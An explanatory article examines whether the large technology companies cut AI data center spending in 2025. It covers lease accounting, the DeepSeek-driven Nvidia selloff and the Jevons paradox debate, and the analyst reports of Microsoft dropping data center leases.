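# Did Big Tech Pull Back on AI Spending in 2025? The DeepSeek Selloff and Microsoft's Canceled Data Center Leases

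## How data center spending is planned, leased and reported

In early 2025 investors read two events as signs that the largest technology companies would soon cut their spending on AI data centers. On January 27, DeepSeek-R1, a cheap AI model from a Chinese company, set off a record fall in the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Starting in February, the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was dropping data center leases. Nvidia's share price reflected investors' expectations of its future sales, and TD Cowen's reports concerned space that Microsoft might have used years later, so neither was a figure for spending. The implications of either event for spending depend on how these companies plan, lease and account for their data centers.

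### Who spends, and on what

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta are hyperscalers, the firms that run cloud data centers at the largest scale. Most of their data center spending counts as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft assumes useful lives of two to six years for servers and network equipment and five to 15 years for buildings. Chips made up roughly half of its capex in the September 2025 quarter, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm that follows the company. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) put the share of short-lived assets, mainly chips, at about two thirds, and a quarter later it was about three quarters.

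The four companies spent roughly $230 billion in 2024. According to their annual reports, Amazon paid about $83 billion for property and equipment (warehouses included), Alphabet about $53 billion and Meta about $37 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so its calendar-year total of $55.6 billion is calculated from its fiscal-2024 accounts and the cash flow statement in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the March 2025 quarter. These figures are all cash payments and exclude finance leases, which Microsoft includes in its reported capex.

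Microsoft names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025. When TD Cowen's first report came out, the company repeated its promise to spend over $80 billion on infrastructure "this FY". Only about four months of that fiscal year remained, and the promise didn't cover spending after June 2025. Microsoft had already paid $30.7 billion for property and equipment in the first six months, before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, at one point mistakenly describes the $80 billion as money for the coming year.

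Companies also publish guidance, their own forecasts of results or spending, and investors judge each quarter against it. Spending below guidance can look like a cut even when the cause is a late delivery. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the September 2026 quarter but reported $45.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the earnings call that the gap arose because outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

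### One lease, from letter to customers

A hyperscaler can build and own a data center (self-build) or rent one from a developer. The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) of power, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. A large data center has a capacity of about 100 MW. Microsoft added about 1 GW of capacity in the June 2026 quarter.

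In a hypothetical 100 MW lease with round numbers, a hyperscaler agrees to pay $150 million a year for 15 years, or $2.25 billion in total.

In January 2025 the company signs a letter of intent, a preliminary and usually non-binding agreement to lease the space. TD Cowen describes "statements of qualifications" as a similar step before a lease. The company can still withdraw, often just by letting the letter expire. This stage has no standard length, though several months of negotiation would be ordinary. The letter adds nothing to capex and need not appear in the company's filings, so outsiders learn of it only if somebody involved talks.

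The binding lease follows in July 2025. The space is now pre-leased, meaning it is under contract but not yet in use. Canceling becomes expensive because the company owes the rent unless it negotiates a release or the landlord breaks a term of the contract. Landlords sometimes miss deadlines for power and construction. According to TD Cowen, Microsoft cited such delays when it voided agreements, as Meta had done earlier. Some of Microsoft's signed leases also remain subject to conditions.

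Signing a lease does not immediately add to capex. Until its term begins, the lease appears only in a note to the accounts, as an uncommenced lease. The wait can be short if the building already exists. If the developer has to start from bare land, it often takes a year or two, and a new grid connection can add more time. BTW Media, a trade outlet, lists the steps needed before space is usable: land and permits, the utility connection, construction, electrical and cooling systems, network links and testing. The leases that Microsoft had signed but not begun in June 2025 were due to start between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2031. A year later, the latest start date had moved to fiscal 2033.

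Microsoft's figure for uncommenced leases in June 2026, $329.1 billion, counts every future payment at face value, interest included, so it is larger than the capex those leases will add. The company's table of contractual obligations shows $443.5 billion of lease payments due, which is the $114.4 billion of payments on leases already running plus the full $329.1 billion. The imaginary lease would add $2.25 billion to the uncommenced figure and considerably less to capex.

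In July 2027 the landlord hands over the space and the lease commences. If it is a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, Microsoft counts the full principal (the payments minus interest) as capex in that quarter. At 4.5% a year, the average rate on Microsoft's finance leases in June 2026, the principal on fifteen payments of $150 million is about $1.6 billion. If it is an operating lease, which accountants treat as rent, Microsoft adds nothing to capex and records the rent as an expense year by year. Leaving after the lease commences usually means paying for empty space or finding another tenant, although some of Microsoft's leases include options to terminate.

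The chips come next, and the hyperscaler normally buys them itself. Their cost enters capex as they arrive, on top of anything the lease has added. Installation takes weeks or months and has been getting faster. Over fiscal 2026, Microsoft nearly halved the time between a chip's arrival and first use in its largest regions. Chip spending is also the easiest for a company to slow. On the July 2026 call, an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. She answered that chips have relatively short lead times, so if demand changed "you just slow down", and added that Microsoft could also shift the timing of its own building work.

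When customers start using the machines, in late 2027 in this example, the company earns revenue and deducts the chips' cost from profit over their short useful lives. It records no more capex on the chips until it replaces them.

Suppose the company had let the letter of intent expire in February 2025. For this lease, its reported capex for 2025 and 2026 would have been the same. The difference would have come in the quarter beginning July 2027, the first of Microsoft's fiscal 2028, and only if the lease would have counted as a finance lease. If the chips had gone into another building, total capex would have fallen by even less. High capex in the months after a report of dropped leases therefore does not show that the report was wrong. A company that expected less demand could cut chip purchases within a few quarters, long before any dropped lease reduced its reported capex.

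### How $15 billion left Microsoft's capex without leaving its plans

Whether a lease is a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on how long the company expects the building to last. One test under US accounting rules makes a lease a finance lease if it runs for the major part of the asset's remaining economic life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building expected to last 15 years covers 100% of the building's life, so it is a finance lease. If the company expects the building to last 25 years, the same lease covers 60% and can be an operating lease, provided it doesn't meet any of the other tests for a finance lease, one of which compares the value of the payments with the value of the building. In the example above, this change would remove $1.6 billion from capex, although the company would still occupy the same 100 MW and pay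 the landlord the same $2.25 billion.

Microsoft made this change in July 2026. On the July 29 call, Hood said that from the start of fiscal 2027 the company would assume that its data centers and office buildings last 25 years instead of 15, citing its operating history. The annual report of the same date still gives the old range because it covers the year that had just ended. Under the longer assumption, more future data center leases would become operating leases and drop out of capex. Hood said that apart from this, "our calendar year 2026 CapEx investment expectations remain unchanged", but the accounting change brought the forecast to approximately $175 billion.

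The earlier figure was about $190 billion, which BTW Media dates to April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the reduction as an accounting change that did not affect actual spending, and Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, read it the same way in a note quoted by CFO Dive. Both relied on Hood's explanation. Microsoft has not published a list of the leases that moved, so outsiders cannot check the $15 billion lease by lease. The explanation is consistent with how lease accounting works, and management also said it expected capex to grow in fiscal 2027.

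The new estimate took effect in July, so the whole $15 billion has to come from leases due to start in the second half of 2026. Microsoft still recorded $7.4 billion of finance leases in the September 2026 quarter, so the change did not turn every lease into an operating lease. The amounts are large because most of the company's new leases had previously counted as capex. In fiscal 2026 it took on $24.6 billion of finance leases and $4.6 billion of operating leases. Without an adjustment for the change, the drop from $190 billion to $175 billion looks like an 8% cut, which Microsoft says it did not make.

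### What channel checks can and cannot reveal

TD Cowen's reports on Microsoft relied on channel checks, in which an analyst asks landlords, developers and suppliers what they see a company doing. Letters of intent don't appear in a company's accounts, and a lease can take years to show up in capex, so a landlord may know that a tenant has stopped responding long before shareholders could. A good check can establish that a particular agreement lapsed, how many megawatts it covered, where the site was, and the tenant's stated reason.

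Evidence from landlords is much weaker on motive. Data Center Frontier collected four explanations for what TD Cowen had seen: OpenAI was moving some of its computing from Microsoft to Oracle, Microsoft was shifting from leased space to its own buildings, suppliers were running late, or Microsoft had ordered more than it needed. Only the last would mean Microsoft had judged that AI demand had fallen short. A landlord who lost a tenant would see much the same thing in all four cases. Landlords also know little about a company's own construction projects or chip orders, and one who loses a deal may not know that the tenant signed with a competitor in another state.

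Data Center Frontier compared "a couple of hundred megawatts" of canceled leases with an estimated 20 GW of power under lease to Microsoft, and concluded that more than 98% of the company's commitment was intact. It gave no source for the 20 GW. In the same article, it also reported that Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire, which would be at least 5% of that total. Whether to include those is debatable, since agreements that never became leases were never part of the leased total.

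Company filings can later correct only some of this. The figure for leases that have not yet started is a total on a single date. As BTW Media points out, new signings raise it, while cancellations and leases that have started lower it, and Microsoft does not report these changes separately. The total can therefore rise even in a year when the company gave up a lot of space.

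## The DeepSeek selloff of January 2025 and the Jevons paradox reply

The January scare grew out of DeepSeek's claim that it had trained a language model for under $6 million. The company, based in Hangzhou, released the model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could download both models. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and DeepSeek advertised it as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use, depending on the task.

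### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the figure from computing time. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100 that US export rules had allowed into China until October 2023. Most of those hours, 2.664 million, went to pretraining, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

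The company said in the same report that this total left out earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion, though he could not be certain the reports were true. At that price, $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, seven times the published training cost. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the training figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, although DeepSeek had disclosed that omission.

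Training R1 added little to the cost. After the selloff, DeepSeek reported in an expanded version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. That sum also excludes trial runs on a smaller model.

DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design should need about 2.5 million. Meta used about 30.8 million hours on the better H100 to train the largest version of Llama 3, roughly 11 times as many as DeepSeek. Both figures are for a single training run, so comparing them is a fair way to measure DeepSeek's savings. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the hyperscalers' $230 billion of capex in 2024 is not fair, because that capex paid for entire data centers, computing that serves customers,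 and Amazon's warehouses.

### What investors sold on January 27

V3's training cost had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week when shares fell. Over the preceding weekend, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares dropped just under 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. Reuters put the loss of market value at $592.7 billion in a report that Dawn published as *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). The loss was more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Bloomberg's figure was $589 billion, which also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. A slightly different count of Nvidia's shares would be enough to explain the gap.

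The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, but the losses were very uneven. The table combines the Reuters figures with those Hansen and Alpert compiled for Morningstar in *AI Stock Rout* (2025).

| Company | Main business here | Share price, January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data center equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
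| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | −2.1% |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | +1.9% |

Companies that supply data centers with equipment, chips or electricity lost far more than the companies that build them. Meta's stock rose, which probably would not have happened if investors had lost faith in AI as a business. The pattern is consistent with investors expecting only that hyperscalers would spend less, which would reduce their suppliers' revenue. Some suppliers' stocks were also vulnerable to a large drop because their prices were already high. Power companies had rallied on hopes of data center demand, and Nvidia was trading at 56 times its earnings.

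Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if DeepSeek's model was as good as it looked, it could mean "less demand for chips", less need for new power plants and less need for large data centers. The argument also assumed that other companies would copy DeepSeek's methods, which was likely, since DeepSeek had published them. Finally, it assumed that demand for AI was more or less fixed, so that using less computing for each task would mean buying fewer chips. Investors had no evidence for that last assumption in January 2025, and most of the replies attacked it.

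Some analysts rejected the conclusion the same day. Brian Colello of Morningstar kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share, below the price before the selloff and above the price after it. He doubted that the big cloud companies would pause spending, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

Nvidia's shares nearly returned to their old price of $142.62 in February, then fell again in the spring, when US tariffs and tighter limits on chip sales to China gave investors other reasons to sell. They closed above that price again in June 2025. Because of those later shocks, the delay of more than four months is a poor measure of how long the worry about DeepSeek lasted.

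### How the biggest chip buyers replied

On the day of the selloff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on LinkedIn, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient and easier to get (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The reference was to William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who in 1865 disputed the hope that better steam engines would save Britain's coal. Engines that burned less coal made it cheaper to turn a wheel, so factories found more uses for turning wheels, and the country could end up burning more coal than before. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) compares AI chips to coal and runs of an AI model to turns of the wheel. The column also explains the timing of Nadella's post. Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, and he wanted investors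 to see the news in a way that favored his company.

On Microsoft's earnings call two days later, on January 29, Nadella said that software improvements had typically cut the cost of running AI more than tenfold with each generation of models, so DeepSeek's savings continued a trend Microsoft already knew (Microsoft, 2025). He expected falling token prices to increase demand, because "people can consume more" and developers write more applications. But he also saw the rapid improvement in hardware and software as a reason to spread purchases out, saying "you don't want to buy too much of anything at one time".

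Mark Zuckerberg was much less sure. On Meta's (2025) call the same day, he said it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" about the effect on capex. He expected a larger share of computing to go to inference, which is running a finished model for its users, and a smaller share to pretraining. He argued that this wouldn't mean less computing overall, because reasoning models give better answers with more computing and Meta serves billions of people. He would still "bet" on heavy investment, but he acknowledged that Meta might learn otherwise.

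On Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* on February 4, Sundar Pichai praised DeepSeek's team and said that Google's own small models were among the most efficient available, even compared with DeepSeek's. He argued that the falling cost of using AI would make more uses feasible, and that this was why Alphabet was investing. Two days later, Amazon's Andy Jassy made the most explicit claim about spending. According to GeekWire, he told analysts that when a technology gets cheaper, companies build things they previously couldn't afford and end up spending more on technology in total.

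Each of these men was defending a spending plan to shareholders, and all four companies expected their capex to keep rising. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also rent out computing, so they earn more when customers use more of it. But their interests differed from Nvidia's, because a hyperscaler that needs fewer chips for the same work has lower costs. Dan Romanoff of Morningstar expected Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to gain from cheaper models over the long run. Nadella called falling prices "all good news" for Microsoft, and he could have been right even if Nvidia went on to sell fewer chips. Nvidia said in a statement that inference "requires significant numbers" of its chips.

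None of the four executives gave a figure for how strongly demand responds to price, but they had better evidence of a shortage. Microsoft and Alphabet both reported more demand for AI computing than they could meet, and Jassy said that Amazon's cloud business would be growing faster with more capacity. A company with customers waiting can immediately use any computing it saves, even if lower prices create no new demand. But the shortage might not last. Hood said on Microsoft's January call that the company expected its capacity to be roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June 2025.

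### Amodei's case for spending the savings on better models

Amodei's essay, which came out on January 29, makes a different argument, about training. He wrote that AI labs constantly find ways to get the same result for less. If an improvement doubles efficiency, a lab can spend $5 million to train a model as capable as one that used to cost $10 million. He argued that labs instead keep or raise their budgets and train a more capable model, because it is worth so much more. Efficiency gains therefore lead companies to spend "more, not less" on training, up to the limit of what they can afford.

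This depends on better models continuing to be worth the money and on investors continuing to supply it, not on customers buying more of an existing product.

He also argued that DeepSeek had not beaten the existing trend in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He considered V3 somewhat worse than the best American models of the previous year, so he thought a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 cost between five and nine times less, which fits his claim. If he was right, forecasts of chip demand that already assumed steady efficiency gains needed no revision. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

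Amodei had more at stake than most, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has to persuade investors to pay for ever larger amounts of computing. His essay also argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back DeepSeek among others. His judgment that V3 was the weaker model comes from a competitor, and Anthropic has not published the exact cost of training Sonnet.

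### When cheaper AI needs more chips

Whether Nadella's version holds depends on one quantity, the price elasticity of demand: the percentage by which demand rises when price falls by one percent. Suppose that a task takes an amount of computing c, that its price moves in step with c, and that the elasticity is e. The number of tasks people pay for then varies as c^(−e). Total computing is the number of tasks multiplied by c, so it varies as c^(1−e). If c falls tenfold, the results are these:

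| Elasticity (e) | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times the old level |

Use of AI rises in every row, but chip demand grows only if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, Nadella's prediction that use would skyrocket could come true and about two thirds of the chips would still be idle.

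In *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*, published soon after the selloff, *The Economist* doubted that the Jevons paradox would apply to AI. It accepted that the paradox is real and gave the example of lamps, which have become vastly more efficient since Babylonian times and are now used to light up everything. But it pointed out that most efficiency gains lead to only a partial rebound in use. Drivers with more economical cars, for instance, travel somewhat farther but still save fuel. The magazine called cases in which the rebound outweighs the whole saving "really quite rare". For AI, a rebound that large depended on whether price was holding customers back. The magazine thought it was not, because only 5% of American firms were using AI at the time, and many of the others found it hard to use or irrelevant to their work.

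That evidence is now out of date. About a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The increase still doesn't settle whether lower prices led to more use, since AI also became far more capable in those two years, and firms may have adopted it for that reason.

*Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), from Chicago Booth's Kent Clark Center, raises a problem that would remain even if chip demand grew. Technology companies' share prices reflected expectations of large, near-monopoly profits from AI, and DeepSeek suggested that the market would be much more competitive. The Jevons reply depends on that competition, because the formula assumes that sellers pass their savings on to customers. If sellers kept the savings as profit, customers would see no lower price and buy no more tasks, and computing would fall tenfold along with c.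 But the competition that forces prices down also reduces the profits that shareholders were counting on.

The number of tokens used per task also changes. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, the first version of R1, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each token may have been cheap, but the model used many more of them per question. Zuckerberg and Pichai both had this in mind when they said that reasoning models would move computing toward inference. The extra tokens make chip demand higher than the formula predicts from token prices alone.

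The research group Epoch AI expected more efficient training methods to increase spending on computing, but it warned that the comparison with energy is misleading. Most studies find that rebounds in energy use today are too weak to raise total consumption.

### How far prices fell afterward

The price cuts that frightened investors in January 2025 were small compared with those that followed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average.

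Estimates of how fast prices fall vary with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another study that found drops of about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on a harder one. These figures are all for a fixed level of performance. Many customers move to a better model when one appears, so the price they pay falls more slowly.

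With a 13-fold fall in c, the formula gives 3.6 times as much computing at an elasticity of 1.5 and 0.28 of the old level at 0.5. It is hard to tell from market totals which elasticity is closer to the truth. The price of a token fell more than 90% between 2023 and mid-2026 while spending on language models rose, according to Fortune (2026). That doesn't prove an elasticity above 1, because price wasn't the only thing that changed. A price cut alone raises spending only if purchases grow by a larger factor than the price falls, but the models also got better, software companies built products around them, and many more people learned to use them. Each of those changes would have raised spending at any price. To isolate the effect of price, an economist would need something like a sudden price cut on an otherwise unchanged model, and even that would capture only the response over weeks or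 months, before customers had time to build anything new.

Data on individual companies have a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Amodei had predicted that labs would put their savings into better models, and Nadella that customers would use more AI. Because these totals combine training with serving customers, they don't show how much of the growth came from each.

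## Microsoft's dropped leases and paused projects, late 2024 to April 2025

Microsoft was already slowing some of its data center work when DeepSeek-R1 came out. In late December 2024, it disclosed a pause at its $3.3 billion campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Pauses Construction on Second Phase of Wisconsin Data Center* (2025) reported the pause on January 3. Work continued on the first phase, but Microsoft had stopped early construction on the second while it evaluated "scope and recent changes in technology", according to ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center*. Investors took far more notice seven weeks later, when TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was also dropping leases.

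### TD Cowen's notes of February and March

On Friday, February 21, 2025, TD Cowen analysts Michael Elias, Cooper Belanger and Gregory Williams told clients that their channel checks showed Microsoft had canceled US leases for "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two private data center operators. They said Microsoft had also let more than 1 GW of agreements on larger sites expire and walked away from several deals of about 100 MW each (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). They also found that Microsoft had moved a considerable part of its planned international spending to the US.

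Microsoft had also pulled back on turning statements of qualifications, which don't bind the tenant, into leases. According to GIXtools' *Questions arise about reasons why Microsoft has cancelled data center lease plans*, TD Cowen had found that close to 100% of these statements became leases, and that landlords took them as the signal to start building. A landlord could therefore lose money if no lease followed. The analysts couldn't tell whether Microsoft was delaying the leases or had abandoned them.

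The TD Cowen analysts' "initial reaction" was that Microsoft might have more space than it needed, though they stressed that this was only an interpretation. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft cancels 200MW of AI data center leases* (2025) quotes their reasoning. In 2023 and the first half of 2024, Microsoft had leased space based on a forecast that included extra work for OpenAI. TD Cowen took the Wisconsin site, which it believed was meant for OpenAI, as a sign that the forecast had since changed. Some of the space could not easily serve ordinary cloud customers instead. Microsoft had cited building and power delays, which TD Cowen treated as merely a justification.

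On Monday, February 24, the same analysts gave more weight to OpenAI moving new work to other suppliers, including Oracle. They called the overall effect "net neutral for third-party data center demand". Demand from Google, Meta and the Oracle–SoftBank partnership had grown over the year, and Amazon's had held steady.

According to TheFly's summary, another TD Cowen note linked the canceled leases specifically to supply chain and power problems that had pushed back the landlords' delivery dates. The summary dates the note only to "Friday", but its comments on Oracle, Google, Meta and Amazon match those of February 24, and the headlines published alongside it come from about the same days, so the note is probably from late February, not the spring. If so, TD Cowen described the delays both as a pretext for the cancellations and as their cause within about a week.

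TD Cowen reported the largest figure on March 26, writing that Microsoft had walked away from 2 GW of pending leases in the US and Europe over the previous six months. Microsoft had also deferred and canceled existing leases in the past month. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* quotes TD Cowen as saying that the retreat from new leases was "largely driven by the decision to not support incremental Open AI training workloads", while the cancellations and deferrals pointed to "data center oversupply relative to its current demand forecast". The Reuters report by Babu and Lamba (2025), *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, opened by attributing the whole 2 GW to oversupply, which made the note sound gloomier about AI demand than it was. It also included TD Cowen's finding that Google had taken over space abroad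 and Meta had done so in the US.

TD Cowen's explanation changed less than the headlines did, and it included OpenAI from the first note. TD Cowen used "oversupply" to mean more data center space than Microsoft's own forecast required. That forecast would shrink if OpenAI expanded elsewhere, even if global demand for AI computing stayed the same.

### Ohio, Wisconsin and Microsoft's answers

By March, Microsoft had paused more work on land it owned. Wisconsin Public Radio (2025) reported on March 21 that preliminary work on the later phases at Mount Pleasant had restarted and then stopped again. CBS 58's *Microsoft halts construction on portions of the $3.3B Mount Pleasant campus* cited a source who called such pauses "not abnormal" and unrelated to the trade war. Microsoft eventually resumed work, and its *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* (2026) describes construction across multiple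 phases.

On April 3 Bloomberg, relying mostly on unnamed people familiar with the projects, reported that Microsoft had also pulled back on sites in Indonesia, the UK, Australia, Illinois and North Dakota. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) describes pullbacks that differed by site. Microsoft had stopped building parts of a campus it owned near Jakarta. In London it was holding off on a 210 MW site, which the developer had begun showing to others. In North Dakota it had negotiated with the developer Applied Digital for so long that its exclusive right to the site lapsed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, confirmed on the record that Microsoft had backed away from a proposal for more capacity, and said it had found another buyer.

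Microsoft then confirmed that it was pausing $1 billion of data centers at three sites near Columbus, Ohio, which it had announced in October 2024. The furthest along was a $420 million building in New Albany, where a contractor had started clearing land in November, according to ENR's *Microsoft hits pause button on $1B in data centers in Ohio*. The company now planned to reserve two of the three sites for farmland. *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's cloud operations, as writing that "we are slowing or pausing some early-stage projects".

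Walsh's statement went further than anything Microsoft had said about the leases. In February, the company had told TD Cowen that it "may strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" but would grow strongly in all regions. Data Center Dynamics (2025) noted that Microsoft repeated this statement word for word after the March note, although the reported amount had grown tenfold. Both times, Microsoft also repeated its plan to spend $80 billion in the year to June.

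On the April 30 earnings call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked what was happening to the data center strategy. Nadella replied that "we've always been making adjustments to build, lease, what pace we build", and that investors were just paying closer attention. He said Microsoft didn't want one big data center in one region when its customers were all over the world, or buildings suited to a kind of computing work that was changing (Microsoft, 2025). Hood added that it can take five to seven years to go from buying land to fitting out a building. Microsoft was still short of data center space, and Hood now expected some shortages of AI capacity to last beyond June. Neither said how much capacity the company had given up.

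### Amazon's paused lease talks

On April 21, Wells Fargo analysts wrote that Amazon's cloud division had also paused some lease talks, especially outside the US. They didn't know how large the pause was and hadn't heard of any canceled leases. Amazon was "digesting aggressive recent lease-up deals", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Amazon has halted some data center leasing talks, analysts say* (2025).

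They also doubted that it meant much. They wrote that such periods usually lasted six to 12 months, citing Google, which had walked away from close to 2 GW of signed leases in 2024 and was leasing aggressively again in 2025. Kevin Miller, Amazon's vice president for global data centers, replied on LinkedIn that the company pursues several sites for the same need and drops the others once it has chosen one. He called this "routine capacity management", according to Bisnow's *Amazon The Latest Tech Giant To Pause Data Center Leasing*, and said Amazon's expansion plans had not fundamentally changed recently. Amazon had an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing in the Wells Fargo note contradicted him, and the note is weak evidence of a retreat across the industry.

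### SemiAnalysis's estimates

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data center buildings and sells its data to investors, thought the market was watching the wrong number. In *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), it reported that the 2 GW consisted only of non-binding letters of intent. Microsoft had walked away from considerably more than 2 GW, it said, but still had about 5 GW under binding contract, due to open between 2025 and 2028.

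SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft signed more than 60% of all new leases for ready-to-use data center space from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. By June 2024, Microsoft had more pre-leased capacity than the other four large buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) combined, and it was talking to almost every landlord in the market. It then stopped signing leases, but SemiAnalysis considered the freeze unimportant in the short run because most of the lost space would have opened in 2027 or later.

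SemiAnalysis was more concerned about the data centers Microsoft was building itself. Microsoft had frozen 1.5 GW of these projects that were due to open in 2025 and 2026, including some campuses of several hundred megawatts. SemiAnalysis published photographs of sites where groundwork was progressing slowly but no building shells were going up, and reported that Microsoft had delayed or canceled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. Its November 2025 article *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, put the whole pause at over 3.5 GW of capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have built by 2028.

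| Amount | What it counts | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of hundred MW | US leases canceled by February 2025 | TD Cowen |
| Over 1 GW | Agreements on larger sites that lapsed by February 2025 | TD Cowen |
| 2 GW | Pending leases dropped in the six months to March 2025 | TD Cowen |
| About 5 GW | Binding leases kept, not yet in use | SemiAnalysis |
| 1.5 GW | Frozen self-build, due in 2025 and 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
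| Over 3.5 GW | All paused capacity, due by 2028 | SemiAnalysis |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice. All are outside estimates, and the public can't check a count of lapsed letters the way it can check a photograph of an empty lot. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial reason to show that it knew more than Wall Street, and only its paying clients can see the site-by-site data behind its totals.

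If Microsoft still had 5 GW on order, the leases that TD Cowen first reported as canceled equaled about 4% of that. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel later put Microsoft's total capacity in 2028 at about 9.5 GW, down from the 12 to 13 GW he had forecast before the pause. By his estimates, the pause removed roughly a quarter of the capacity he had expected. His estimates also make Data Center Frontier's unsourced figure of 20 GW under lease in early 2025 very hard to believe.

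### Oversupply, OpenAI, late delivery or routine

A company can be short of space in 2025 and still have ordered too much for 2028, so the shortages Hood described don't rule out oversupply. Nadella had predicted in February that "there will be an overbuild" of AI infrastructure. But Google and Meta wanted the space Microsoft gave up, which suggests that any surplus was Microsoft's own. Their interest doesn't prove that AI demand would justify all the building, because in a bubble they would have been leasing too much as well. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, warned the same week as TD Cowen's March note that he could see "the beginning of some kind of bubble".

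The evidence for OpenAI's role is better. On January 21, 2025, the two companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal on new capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called the pullback "pretty localized" to Microsoft and linked it to that change. He had a reason to reassure investors about demand from other customers, but TD Cowen reached a similar view from its own inquiries. Much of OpenAI's growth went to other suppliers, though a new commitment from OpenAI helped lift Microsoft's commercial bookings by 18% in the March quarter.

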